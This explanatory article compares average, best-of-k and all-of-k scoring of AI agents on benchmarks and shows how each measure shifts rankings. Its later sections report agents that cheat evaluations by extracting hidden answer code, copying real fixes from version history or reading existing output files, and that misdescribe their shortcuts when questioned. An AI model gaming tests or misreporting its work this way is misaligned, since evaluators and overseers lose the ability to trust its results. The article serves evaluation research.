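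Much of the reversal comes from easy families. In eight of the 14, both o1 and o1-preview have a best-of-ten of 100%, which removes o1-preview's lead of about six points in average score there. The best-of-ten comparison therefore depends on the other six families. Of these, o1 gains most in Avoid Shutdown, where the agent has to make sure that a program will still write a value to a file after the agent has stopped, while an adversary may try to prevent it.

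The version of o1 in the test also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes adjusted their harnesses to help it recover. Any remaining fault of this kind would lower the average every time it spoiled an attempt, but would lower best-of-ten only if it spoiled all ten attempts at a task. So best-of-ten may have favored o1 for reasons unrelated to task difficulty.

We can't tell from either the average or the best-of-ten scores whether o1 or o1-preview was better at these tasks. If we compare the two models family by family, o1-preview leads on the average by 5.0 points, with a standard error of 5.2, and o1 leads on best-of-ten by 3.9 points, with a standard error of 4.0.

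On Hard Sad Servers, the family of eight Linux repairs, the older Sonnet passed 23 of its 80 attempts and o1 passed 28. Sonnet's passes all fell on four of the eight variants, while o1's were spread over seven, so o1 leads by 6 points on the average but by 38 on best-of-ten. The larger gap is still only three variants. Even if o1 solved every variant that Sonnet solved, chance would produce a gap this large between equally good models one time in four.

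In the long families, best-of-ten depends on very few successful attempts. Debug ML asks the agent to repair a faulty training run and has two variants, so each model made 20 attempts. o1 and both Sonnets each passed once, for an average of 5%. That one pass solves one of the two variants, so best-of-ten is 50%. The published table gives both scores a standard error of ±0, which can't be right.

The three models with one pass in Debug ML have averages of 12%, 18% and 22% over the long families, and all three have a best-of-ten of 50%. Their averages differ because of Copycat LLM API, in which the model must build a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' keys. The newer Sonnet succeeded in six of ten attempts and o1 in three, but best-of-ten requires only one success. o1-preview succeeded twice but never passed Debug ML, so its best-of-ten was 33%. A single pass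 in Debug ML would have closed this 17-point gap, and a model with a true success rate of 5% there would still fail all 20 attempts about 36% of the time.

The institutes lead their summary of the security results with best-of-ten scores, but they lead their summary of the software engineering results with averages. They report software engineering averages of 50% for o1 and 67% for the newer Sonnet. The six software families in the results table give slightly different averages of 54% and 66%, and best-of-ten scores of 91% and 93%. If the institutes had used best-of-ten for software engineering too, o1 would have been about level with Sonnet instead of well behind.

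Best-of-ten hides a difference between two models on some of the British institute's own 47 hacking challenges. On three operating-system tasks at the level of a security apprentice, o1 and the older Sonnet both have a best-of-ten of 60%, but o1 averages 60% and the older Sonnet 13%. The exact figures are doubtful, since a plain share of three tasks can't be 60%. The main result for apprentice-level tasks is also uncertain, because o1's best-of-ten is given as 46% in one place, level with the newer Sonnet, and as 36% in another.

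### Long software projects

Tests from October and November 2026 report two or more of these measures for current models, although with three or four attempts instead of ten. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each a software project of 5 to 15 steps in which the agent builds on its own earlier code. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then updates it for successive versions of the language. An attempt solves the task only if every step gets full credit. Nine models attempted each task four times, and the table shows results for the top six.

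| Model | Average | Best-of-four | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 15.9% | 11 |

Gemini 4 Argon is nearly eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the average score but about three points ahead on best-of-four. The percentages imply that Fable had 49 successful attempts across 17 tasks. Argon had 28 across 19 tasks, so it must have solved at least ten of those tasks only once.

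Fable's higher average comes from the 18 tasks in which the agent has to make an existing library run faster. Fable succeeded 33 times on those tasks and Argon 12 times. On the other 51 tasks, they succeeded 16 times each.

Argon's lead on best-of-four is only two tasks, 19 to 17, and could be chance. Even if Argon solved all 17 of Fable's tasks and two more, when two equally good models differ on only two tasks, one of them will solve both half the time. Zeng and colleagues give 95% intervals only for the averages, and these overlap, running from 9.8% to 26.1% for Fable and from 5.8% to 15.2% for Argon. Because the models faced the same tasks, these intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about the difference between them. Fable's lead on the average therefore has somewhat better support than Argon's on best-of-four, but neither is certain.

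The two models also used different harnesses. Fable ran in Claude Code at the maximum reasoning effort, and Argon ran in a simpler harness, mini-swe-agent, at "high" effort. A harness can change how much a model gains from extra attempts. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, five attempts raised Devstral-2's score by about 25 points in the richer harness but by only 13 in the minimal one, from 63.5% to 76.2%. This cut the difference between the harnesses from 28 points to about 16.

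One task in *Multi-step SWE* shows how the two measures differ. The agent has to write a tool that runs Ethereum transactions and update it through 14 versions of the network's rules. Nine models made four attempts each, and three of the 36 attempts succeeded, two by Claude Opus 5.5 and one by GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus averages 50% and Sol 25%, but both score 100% on best-of-four.

### Finding and repairing security flaws

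*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, which allows firmer conclusions. It uses 250 copies of real software projects with new security flaws planted in them. The agent receives a project and a description of the threats to it, but no hint about the flaw, and has an hour to find and repair the flaw. A repair passes if it blocks the exploits and the software still works. Eleven agents each had four attempts at every task.

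| Model | Average | Best-of-four | All-of-four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fourth of the eleven agents on the average and fifth on best-of-four, but first on all-of-four. It passed 138 tasks on every attempt, more than any other agent, and had mixed results on only 44. It usually repairs a flaw on every attempt or on none, so further attempts add little. Refusals may partly explain this, because the test counts them as failures, and a safety filter that blocks a task every time lowers best-of-four as much as the average.

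DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeds on some attempts and fails on others in 92 tasks, more than twice as many as Astra. Counting the best of four attempts raises its score by 16 points and moves it ahead of Astra.

As in the software projects, that lead is only two tasks, 184 against 182, and is no evidence that DeepSeek can repair more flaws. The other two differences between these models are much larger than the noise. DeepSeek averages 6.6 points lower, which puts it in a lower tier in the statistical model that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues fitted to the results. It also has 48 more tasks with a mixed record, about five times the standard error of that difference, even if we ignore that both agents faced the same tasks. So DeepSeek is clearly less consistent than Astra, but it roughly catches up with four attempts.

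Best-of-four separates Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra better than the average does, although the average is usually the less noisy measure on hard tasks. The two agents are 2.9 points apart on the average, and in the fitted model the estimates for the four leading agents overlap. On best-of-four they are 6.4 points apart. Opus passed 33 tasks that Astra never passed, and Astra passed 17 that Opus never passed. Two equally good agents would split 50 such tasks this unevenly only about 3% of the time, but that figure somewhat overstates the evidence because this pair stood out among 55. Each agent can solve tasks that the other can't, but the average also reflects differences in consistency, which favor Astra and narrow the gap.

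Lower in the table, small differences in score produce large changes in rank. Mistral Large 4 falls from eighth on the average to last on best-of-four, while Qwen 3.8 Max rises from ninth to seventh. But on best-of-four, the agents in seventh to tenth place solved 162, 161, 160 and 159 tasks, so their order isn't meaningful. Mistral solved 151, leaving a larger but still small gap of 3.2 points between it and the agent in tenth place.

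The choice of tasks also affects these results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released 100 of the tasks and kept 150 private. On the public tasks, Gemini 4 Argon's best-of-four score is 81.0% and Astra's is 70.0%. On the private tasks, Argon, Astra and DeepSeek all score 74.7%. The private tasks give much less support for a conclusion someone could easily draw from the public tasks alone, that Argon gains far more from repeated attempts than Astra.

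### Everyday errands and business tasks

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as picking a restaurant for four people from old, contradictory web pages, chats and emails. They ran nearly every model in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each setup and 53,100 attempts in total. On average across all pairs of model and harness, the agents passed 44.4% of attempts. They passed 61.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts, and 28.2% all three times.

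The top four models rank in the same order on the average and on all-of-three. Further down, three pairs of adjacent models swap places. The largest change is between Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Claude Opus 5.5. Muse leads by 0.4 points on the average, 47.4% to 47.0%, and trails by 3.4 points on all-of-three, 26.0% to 29.4%. With only 100 tasks, a 3.4-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two models.

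Koc and colleagues also found that the three leading models had average scores within 1.1 points of each other. The standard deviation between runs of the same model in the same harness was typically 2.0 points, so the order of the leaders is uncertain even without a change of measure. The order can also change with the harness. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code.

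The gap between the measures widens with more attempts. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 had the highest best-of-20, at 93.9%, but its all-of-20 was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest all-of-20, at 47.5%. The 30-point difference in all-of-20 is roughly ten times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

(The all-of-20 figures are probably a little too high, because *One Success Isn't Reliability* computes them with a plug-in estimate, the kind of shortcut that overstates consistency. A task with 19 passes in 20 would count as 0.36 instead of 0.)

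GPT-6 Astra again ranks higher when the score rewards consistency. It is fifth on the average, at 58.3%, and second on all-of-20, at 46.9%. It trails Claude Opus 5 by 0.6 points, which is too small a gap to matter. *CWE-bench* found the same tendency on quite different tasks and with a different number of attempts, which makes it more likely that the tendency comes from the model and not from one set of tasks.

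### Rankings also change when nothing else does

Rankings can change even when an evaluator reruns a test with the same measure, agents and tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) has agents make programs run faster, and eight of the agents ran three times on every task. The standard deviation of each agent's overall score across rounds was between 0.6 and 3.9 points. Only the top two agents and the last kept their places in every round. Grok 4.6 beat GLM-5.3-Flash by 2.1 points in the first round and 3.8 in the second, then lost to it by 4.1 in the third.

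The eight agents in *Accelerate Bench* form 28 pairs, and two or three of these (7% to 11%) changed order between any two rounds. In *CWE-bench*, switching from the average to best-of-four reverses five of 55 pairs (9%). In *Multi-step SWE*, it reverses only one of 36, Argon and Fable. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in many ways, but it suggests that a rerun would produce about as many swaps between agents with neighbouring ranks as a change of measure does. A change of measure matters more when it moves a model past others by a wide margin, as with Kimi-K3, or closes a gap that was much larger than the noise, as with DeepSeek and Astra.

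## Best-of-ten when tasks are scored by degree

Some tasks have no clear point at which an agent has succeeded. For example, if the task is to make an image classifier more accurate, one attempt may improve it slightly and another a lot. On such tasks, the scorer gives each attempt a grade, usually between 0 and 1. The average score is the mean of these grades, and best-of-ten is the highest of ten grades on each task, averaged over all tasks.

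Best-of-ten now depends on how much an agent's grades vary as well as on how high they are. If the grades on a task follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected highest of ten is about

$$\mu+1.54\,\sigma$$

Suppose a steady agent and an erratic one both average 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.20. The expected best-of-ten is 0.53 for the steady agent and 0.81 for the erratic one. If the erratic agent's average fell to 0.40, its expected best-of-ten would still be about 0.71. The gap between the expected best score and the average grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.16 standard deviations for five to 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

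*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the counting formula for pass@$k$ to grades. With the grades of $n$ attempts sorted from the lowest, $g_1$, to the highest, $g_n$, the estimate of best-of-$k$ is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{i-1}{k-1}\,g_i$$

Each grade's weight is the chance that it is the highest in a random group of $k$ attempts. With 20 attempts and $k=10$, the top grade gets half the weight, the second 26% and the third 13%, so one freak result matters less than it would if only the top grade counted.

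### Ten attempts at improving a model

In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published results of this kind in their test of o1. US AISI used MLAgentBench, a set of tasks in which an agent improves the quality or speed of a machine learning model. One task is to identify marine wildlife in undersea photographs, and another is to make a language model produce text faster. US AISI left out four of the 13 tasks because they had little or no starter code. Each attempt at the other nine ended after 100 messages or two hours of running tools, and the agent couldn't submit until it had used 25 messages or 30 minutes.

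The institute rescaled every result so that 0 was the performance of the starter code or a simple baseline, and 1 was the best human result on a public leaderboard, or the highest possible value if there was no leaderboard. It raised scores below 0 to 0, lowered scores above 1 to 1, and gave 0 to any attempt with no submission.

The last column below estimates how much a model's ten grades on one task typically varied, based on the standard errors the institute published for each task.

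| Model | Average | Best-of-ten | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.487 ± 0.069 | 0.783 ± 0.054 | 0.22 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0.486 ± 0.061 | 0.725 ± 0.093 | 0.21 |
| o1 | 0.477 ± 0.040 | 0.810 ± 0.038 | 0.31 |
| Sonnet 3.5 (old) | 0.300 ± 0.070 | 0.621 ± 0.088 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.236 ± 0.053 | 0.559 ± 0.098 | 0.23 |

The top three models' average scores are within 0.01 of each other. On best-of-ten, o1 moves from third to first and leads the newer Sonnet by 0.085, largely because its grades vary the most. The standard errors are too large to show that o1 is better, and the institute described the leading models as similar on both measures.

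One task is enough to explain o1's lead over Sonnet. On speeding up the language model, o1 averaged 0.410 with a standard error of 0.146, and Sonnet averaged 0.087 with a standard error of 0.008. For ten scores between 0 and 1 to have these means and standard errors, o1's best attempt must have scored at least 0.87 and Sonnet's at most 0.17. Averaged over eight tasks, that gap adds almost 0.09 to o1's lead. o1's attempts must have been close to all-or-nothing, so best-of-ten works here much as it does for a pass/fail task.

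The normal formula predicts 0.95 for o1's best-of-ten, well above the actual 0.81. Grades can't go above 1, and attempts that score 0 widen the spread without raising the top grade. The formula is more accurate for the older Sonnet, whose average is further below 1. It predicts 0.63, and the actual figure is 0.62.

In the published account, the method section and the results table give ten attempts per task, but a figure caption and a footnote refer to five. Five can't be right, because the highest of five grades is never more than four standard errors above their mean, and the older Sonnet's best grades are on average 0.321 above its means, or 4.8 times its average standard error. The table of results by task also leaves out one of the nine tasks, house prices. The overall averages are exactly the means of the other eight, so house prices doesn't seem to have counted.

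### Choosing the best attempt on the test data

A grade depends partly on which examples are in the test data. Suppose ten attempts produce ten image classifiers, each with a long-run accuracy of 80%. On a test set of 1,000 images, the measured accuracy of each has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to be about 82% accurate, although none of them is better than 80%. With only 100 test images, it will appear to be about 86% accurate.

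Rescaling can magnify this error. If the baseline and the best human result differ by ten points of accuracy, two points of luck add 0.2 to the grade. But classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias is smaller than in this example.

The American institute acknowledges in a footnote that selecting and scoring the best attempt on the same data biases the result upwards. It considered the bias much smaller than the standard error because it was choosing from only a few models. This reason is weak because going from five attempts to ten raises the multiplier only from 1.16 to 1.54, and the size of the test set matters much more. The conclusion may still be correct if the test sets were large.

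The evaluator can correct this by scoring all ten attempts on a separate validation set, picking the best, and grading only that one on the test data. The resulting score is an unbiased estimate for a procedure that a user could follow. The institute also recommends this method, but it reported the uncorrected figure because it considered best-of-several closer to how a developer would use o1.

Results on *MLE-bench* (2024) give some evidence of how much of the best-of-ten score remains when the submission is chosen without seeing test scores. The test is built from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build machine learning models, and it awards an agent's submission a bronze, silver or gold medal by comparing it with the human leaderboard. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the final submission by its test score, instead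 of its validation score, raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. A user can't choose by test score, so can't get this gain.

*AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to agents gaming the scores they report for themselves. The other cause is that agents use the same validation data to guide their search and to choose the winner, so by the end of a long search, the validation score has the same upward bias as a best-of-ten score on test data.

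*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tests a harness that sets aside validation data and hides the answers from the agent, and compares independent attempts with strategies in which later attempts learn from earlier ones. Independent attempts, which best-of-ten assumes, had the highest ceiling, meaning the score when the winning attempt is picked by test score. But the gap between that ceiling and the test score of the attempt picked by validation score was a particular problem for strategies that shared little information between attempts. Strict instructions about validation slightly improved the chosen attempt but lowered the ceiling, so the best-of-ten score would have fallen even though the user got a better result.

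More attempts can even make the chosen one worse. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. A small synthetic test covering 15 DNA-binding proteins replaced a full benchmark covering 53. In one pool of 114 programs, the top scorer on the small test did worse on the full benchmark as the number of candidates grew. The program with the highest small-test score was defective, and a larger set of candidates was more likely to include it. In a second pool, which had no such program, more candidates helped.

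### Pass marks

When evaluators turn grades into passes, the choice of pass mark affects both the average and best-of-ten, and can decide which agent looks better. The table below applies three pass marks to the steady and erratic agents from earlier, both of which have a mean grade of 0.50.

| Pass mark | Steady: average | Steady: best-of-ten | Erratic: average | Erratic: best-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
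| 0.45 | 99% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 1% | 6% | 40% | 99% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 67% |

With a pass mark of 0.45, the steady agent is far ahead on the average and tied on best-of-ten. With a pass mark of 0.55, the steady agent is far behind on both.

The highest grade avoids this arbitrary choice. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for grades between 0 and 1,

$$\text{best-of-}k=\int_0^1\left[1-\bigl(1-p(\tau)\bigr)^k\right]d\tau$$

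where $p(\tau)$ is the chance that one attempt reaches the mark $\tau$. The expression in square brackets is the familiar chance of at least one pass in $k$ attempts. The expected highest grade is therefore the best-of-$k$ pass rate averaged over every possible pass mark.

With a pass mark, best-of-k can be lower than the average grade, which is impossible when scores are only 0 or 1. In *Claw-Eval*, where the mark is 0.75, Ye and colleagues gave the model Nemotron 3 Super three attempts at each of 38 consultations with a simulated user. Its mean grade was 56.2%, but it reached the mark at least once in only five consultations (13.2%) and on all three attempts in none, so its grades must have clustered below the mark. On 161 general office tasks, its mean grade was lower, at 41.7%, but it passed 34.8% of them at least once. Nemotron therefore looks better at consultations when judged by average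 grade, but much better at office work when judged by best-of-three.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether a different mark would have changed the ranking of their 14 models on all-of-three. They used the Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and falls as more pairs of models change places. Marks of 0.70 and 0.80 gave correlations of 0.89 and 0.93 with the original ranking, so about five and three of the 91 pairs changed places. A mark of 0.90 gave a correlation of 0.74, or about 12 pairs. The exact mark near 0.75 therefore makes little difference to the all-of-three ranking. Ye and colleagues give no such correlations for best-of-three, which could respond differently because it depends on an agent's highest grades instead of its lowest.

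Setting a very high pass mark can reverse which method looks better. *MLE-World* (2026) compares ways of deciding which experiments an agent should run, with three attempts at each of 17 Kaggle competitions. The base AIDE method won gold in 11.8% of its attempts, twice Fusion's 5.9%. But Fusion's average position on the human leaderboards was 10.4 percentile points higher, and it produced a valid submission in 96.1% of its attempts, against 78.4% for base AIDE.

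The difference in gold medals is only six attempts against three. In most of the larger competitions, gold means finishing in roughly the top 1%. No method won gold in 12 of the 17 competitions, so the gold rate can't measure progress on those. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the mean percentile. Someone who only cares about winning might still prefer base AIDE, but a difference of three medals is weak evidence for that choice.

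### Repeating published astrophysics

A pass mark can also be a margin of error. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce numerical results from 20 astrophysics papers, divided into 111 tasks. One task is to count the stars in a catalogue that meet four conditions, and the hardest would take a human expert weeks. The agent gets the data, the paper with the relevant numbers masked, and up to six hours. It passes if every number it submits is within a tolerance the paper's authors set.

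Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the seven models, averaged 22% and scored 39% when only its best attempts counted. GPT-5 rose from 18% to 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 15% to 33%, which moved it ahead of GPT-5. Ye, Yuan and colleagues conclude that models "are capable of many replication tasks, but struggle to perform them reliably".

The transcripts offer some support for this reading. Agents often stopped early and wrongly claimed that a task was impossible or needed too much computation. The median run of o4-mini lasted two minutes. An agent that gives up on one attempt and succeeds on the next probably had the ability to do the task both times.

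Lucky guesses are another possible explanation. When Ye, Yuan and colleagues removed the tools for running code and made the models guess, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still got about 5% of the answers right, and other models got up to about 8%. If Sonnet guessed independently at this rate, it would pass 14% of tasks at least once in three attempts, a rise of nine points, but the actual rise was 17 points. Ye, Yuan and colleagues report three attempts per paper in their main text, but their table captions describe averages over six. Six independent guesses could in principle account for the whole rise.

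Guessing probably explains much less than that. A model that has memorized an answer will tend to give the same one each time, so further attempts add little. The researchers also saw no evidence of guessing in their final runs. So the models can probably do some tasks they usually fail. It is more doubtful that they can do many such tasks, since the best model failed about 60% of the benchmark on every attempt.

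This ability would also be hard to use in new research, because an astronomer with three different answers to an open question has no published result to check them against, as the benchmark does. The experts who read the transcripts also found procedural errors that a non-expert could easily miss.

Rerunning the tasks that an agent passed only once would be a better test of the claim. If Sonnet passed them again much more often than 5% of the time, luck would be a poor explanation for the first pass.

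## How wrongly counted successes grow with the number of attempts

A scorer can wrongly pass a failed attempt (a false pass) or wrongly fail a successful one (a false failure). Best-of-ten counts a task as solved if any attempt passes, so false passes affect it much more than false failures do.

Suppose an agent can't do any of the tasks in a test, but the scorer wrongly passes 2% of its attempts. Its average score is 2%. Its chance of at least one false pass in ten attempts at a task is $1-0.98^{10}$, so its expected best-of-ten score is 18%. With a false-pass rate of 5%, the average is 5% and the best-of-ten score is 40%. An agent that really succeeded on 2% or 5% of its attempts at each task would get the same scores.

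Suppose a perfect agent loses 10% of its attempts to crashes unrelated to its ability. Its average score is 90%, but the chance that all ten attempts at a task crash is one in ten billion, so its best-of-ten score stays at practically 100%.

| Agent and fault | Average | Best-of-ten | All-of-ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't do the tasks, 2% false passes | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Can't do the tasks, 5% false passes | 5% | 40% | 0% |
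| Perfect, 10% of attempts crash | 90% | 100% | 35% |

All-of-ten has the opposite weakness. It removes nearly all random false passes but gives the perfect agent only 35%.

On a test with both easy and impossible tasks, false passes make up a growing share of the score as the number of attempts rises. Suppose an agent always passes 30 of 100 tasks and can't do the other 70, and the false-pass rate is again 2%. With one attempt per task, it gets credit for about 31 tasks, and one or two of these are false passes. With ten attempts, it gets credit for 43, of which 13 are false. With 100 attempts, it gets credit for 91, and two-thirds of these are false.

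This growth depends on the errors being random from one attempt to the next. If a faulty scorer passes everything on two of the 100 tasks and makes no other mistakes, the average and best-of-ten scores rise by the same amount, and more attempts don't increase the error. A broken task whose scorer rejects all correct work also lowers both scores equally.

### Guesses and weak tests

An agent can get some tasks right by guessing, as in the astrophysics benchmark. On a question with four options, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

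Weak tests are a more common problem in programming, as Brown and colleagues warned in their 2024 study of repeated attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short problems that OpenAI used to test Codex. They collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them on a much larger set of tests. A program that failed the larger set was a false pass. For example, one program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

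Weaker models had a higher share of false passes. The share also rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems within a few attempts and the remaining problems were more likely to produce false passes. It rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain.

They then asked how many attempts a user who accepts the first passing program should make. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even when computing was free. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to use the model at all.

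The models tested are old, and a subset of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect, so we can learn little about current agents from the exact numbers. But one of the paper's arguments doesn't depend on which models were tested. Suppose a strong model is right on 90% of its single attempts, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct. More attempts can't bring the weak model up to 90%, because even when every task has a passing program, a fifth of those programs will be wrong.

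A small error in the scoring rule can also make a test weak. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tests whether agents can rebuild old software, describes criteria that required an agent to pass 90% of cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 correct designs were enough for full marks, so a design with a proven error passed. The review of that test suite found 28 scorer defects, only two of which let incorrect work pass. Most of the others caused correct work to be rejected, and more attempts can't fix that if the defect affects every attempt.

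### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Even accurate tests may check only part of the job. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automated tests with a fuller review of the same code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in a basic harness, attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, 38% of the time, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 19 points.

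METR staff then read one randomly chosen submission for each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its core function that the tests should have caught. METR estimated that the four would each need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue in the sample.

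Only one of these four passes was false if the score is supposed to show that the agent can write the core function correctly, but all four were false if it is supposed to show that the agent can finish the whole job. Extra attempts would make the score much more misleading as a measure of finishing the whole job. An agent that passes the tests on an issue 38% of the time but never writes mergeable code has a best-of-ten score of 99% on the tests and 0% on mergeable code.

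Four passing submissions are too few to show how large the gap usually is. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on all three points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI submissions without knowing whether a person or a model had written the code. The submissions came from five models and covered 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

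They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests would not be merged. The share of issues with a mergeable solution was on average 24 points lower than the test score. METR doesn't conclude that the models lacked the ability, since the agents had no chance to respond to feedback and better prompting could probably fix many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now.

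The 68% also shows that human reviewers make inconsistent decisions. If evaluators had ten submissions reviewed and counted only the best decision, some submissions would probably be accepted because a reviewer was lenient, just as wrong programs pass weak tests.

### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent may also find a way to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) found so much of this cheating in its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it couldn't give a reliable result. The test measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

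| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

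The time horizon depends on how often single attempts succeed, so cheating can distort a result even without best-of-ten scoring. With best-of-ten, the effect would depend heavily on whether the evaluator caught the cheating. Suppose an agent can do a task honestly every time but cheats on half its attempts. If the evaluator catches all the cheating and counts those attempts as failures, the average falls to 50% while best-of-ten stays at 99.9%. But if an agent can't do the task at all and the evaluator misses a single exploit among the ten attempts, best-of-ten gives the agent full credit.

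Wrongly counted successes are much more common for some models and tests than for others. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used language models to examine 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. They distinguished deliberate exploits from passes in which the scorer was too weak. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software tasks, many agents found the developers' real fix in the project's version history and copied it. The share of passed tasks with a confirmed exploit was 73% for Claude Fable 5, 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

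Luo and colleagues don't attribute the later drop to better behaviour, because some models may have had easier access to the version history or the internet than others. Their measure also rises with the number of attempts, since a task counts as exploited if any passing attempt on it used an exploit. If an agent uses an exploit in 20% of its passing attempts, a task with five passes has a 67% chance of counting as exploited. So even if 73% of tasks count as exploited, the share of attempts that used an exploit could be much smaller.

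Shortcuts may go unnoticed until agents are good enough to find them. CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which agents rerun the code of published research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the records of agents that had nearly reached the maximum score and found that 20 of the tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing output file.

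In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had checked for cheating sometimes tried to take forbidden shortcuts in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Many of these attempts may have failed. The institute found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried. Asking the models afterwards was unreliable because they often either didn't disclose what they had done or described it as allowed.

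### Checking the passes

The most direct remedy is to read the transcript, the full record of what the agent did. UK AISI does this by hand for all its published capability results, and says that the checking delays them. But to remove random false passes from a best-of-ten score, an evaluator can start with the tasks that the agent passed only once or twice. With a false-pass rate of 2%, more than 99% of the impossible tasks that wrongly get credit have just one or two passes, and with a rate of 5%, 97% do.

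In the American institute's test of o1 on 40 security puzzles, the model passed 142 of 400 attempts. It passed 13 of the puzzles every time, which accounts for 130 of the passes. The other five puzzles it solved account for the remaining 12, so an evaluator could check all five by reading only 12 transcripts.

However, an agent that copies a leaked solution may do so on every attempt, making the task look like one of its most reliable successes. The evaluator therefore also needs to check some of the tasks with many passes. Language models can help search the transcripts. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read every attempt, and people then checked each suspected exploit against the agent's commands, the instructions and the scorer. The published audit lists the confirmed exploits and 11 borderline cases that the reviewers did not count.

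Even careful checks can miss false passes. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, built a detector that flags answers with no sign of a calculation behind them. To test it, they planted correct answers in runs that the detector had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when the answer just appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 when a program in the run had printed it. People also disagree about how to classify passes. Two researchers on the Scale AI audit by Luo and colleagues independently sorted 39 passing attempts into legitimate, unearned and deliberately exploited, and agreed on 31.

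Requiring two passes in ten is much cheaper, but it also removes genuine successes.

| Chance of a pass on one attempt | At least one pass in ten | At least two passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 2% |
| 5% | 40% | 9% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% |

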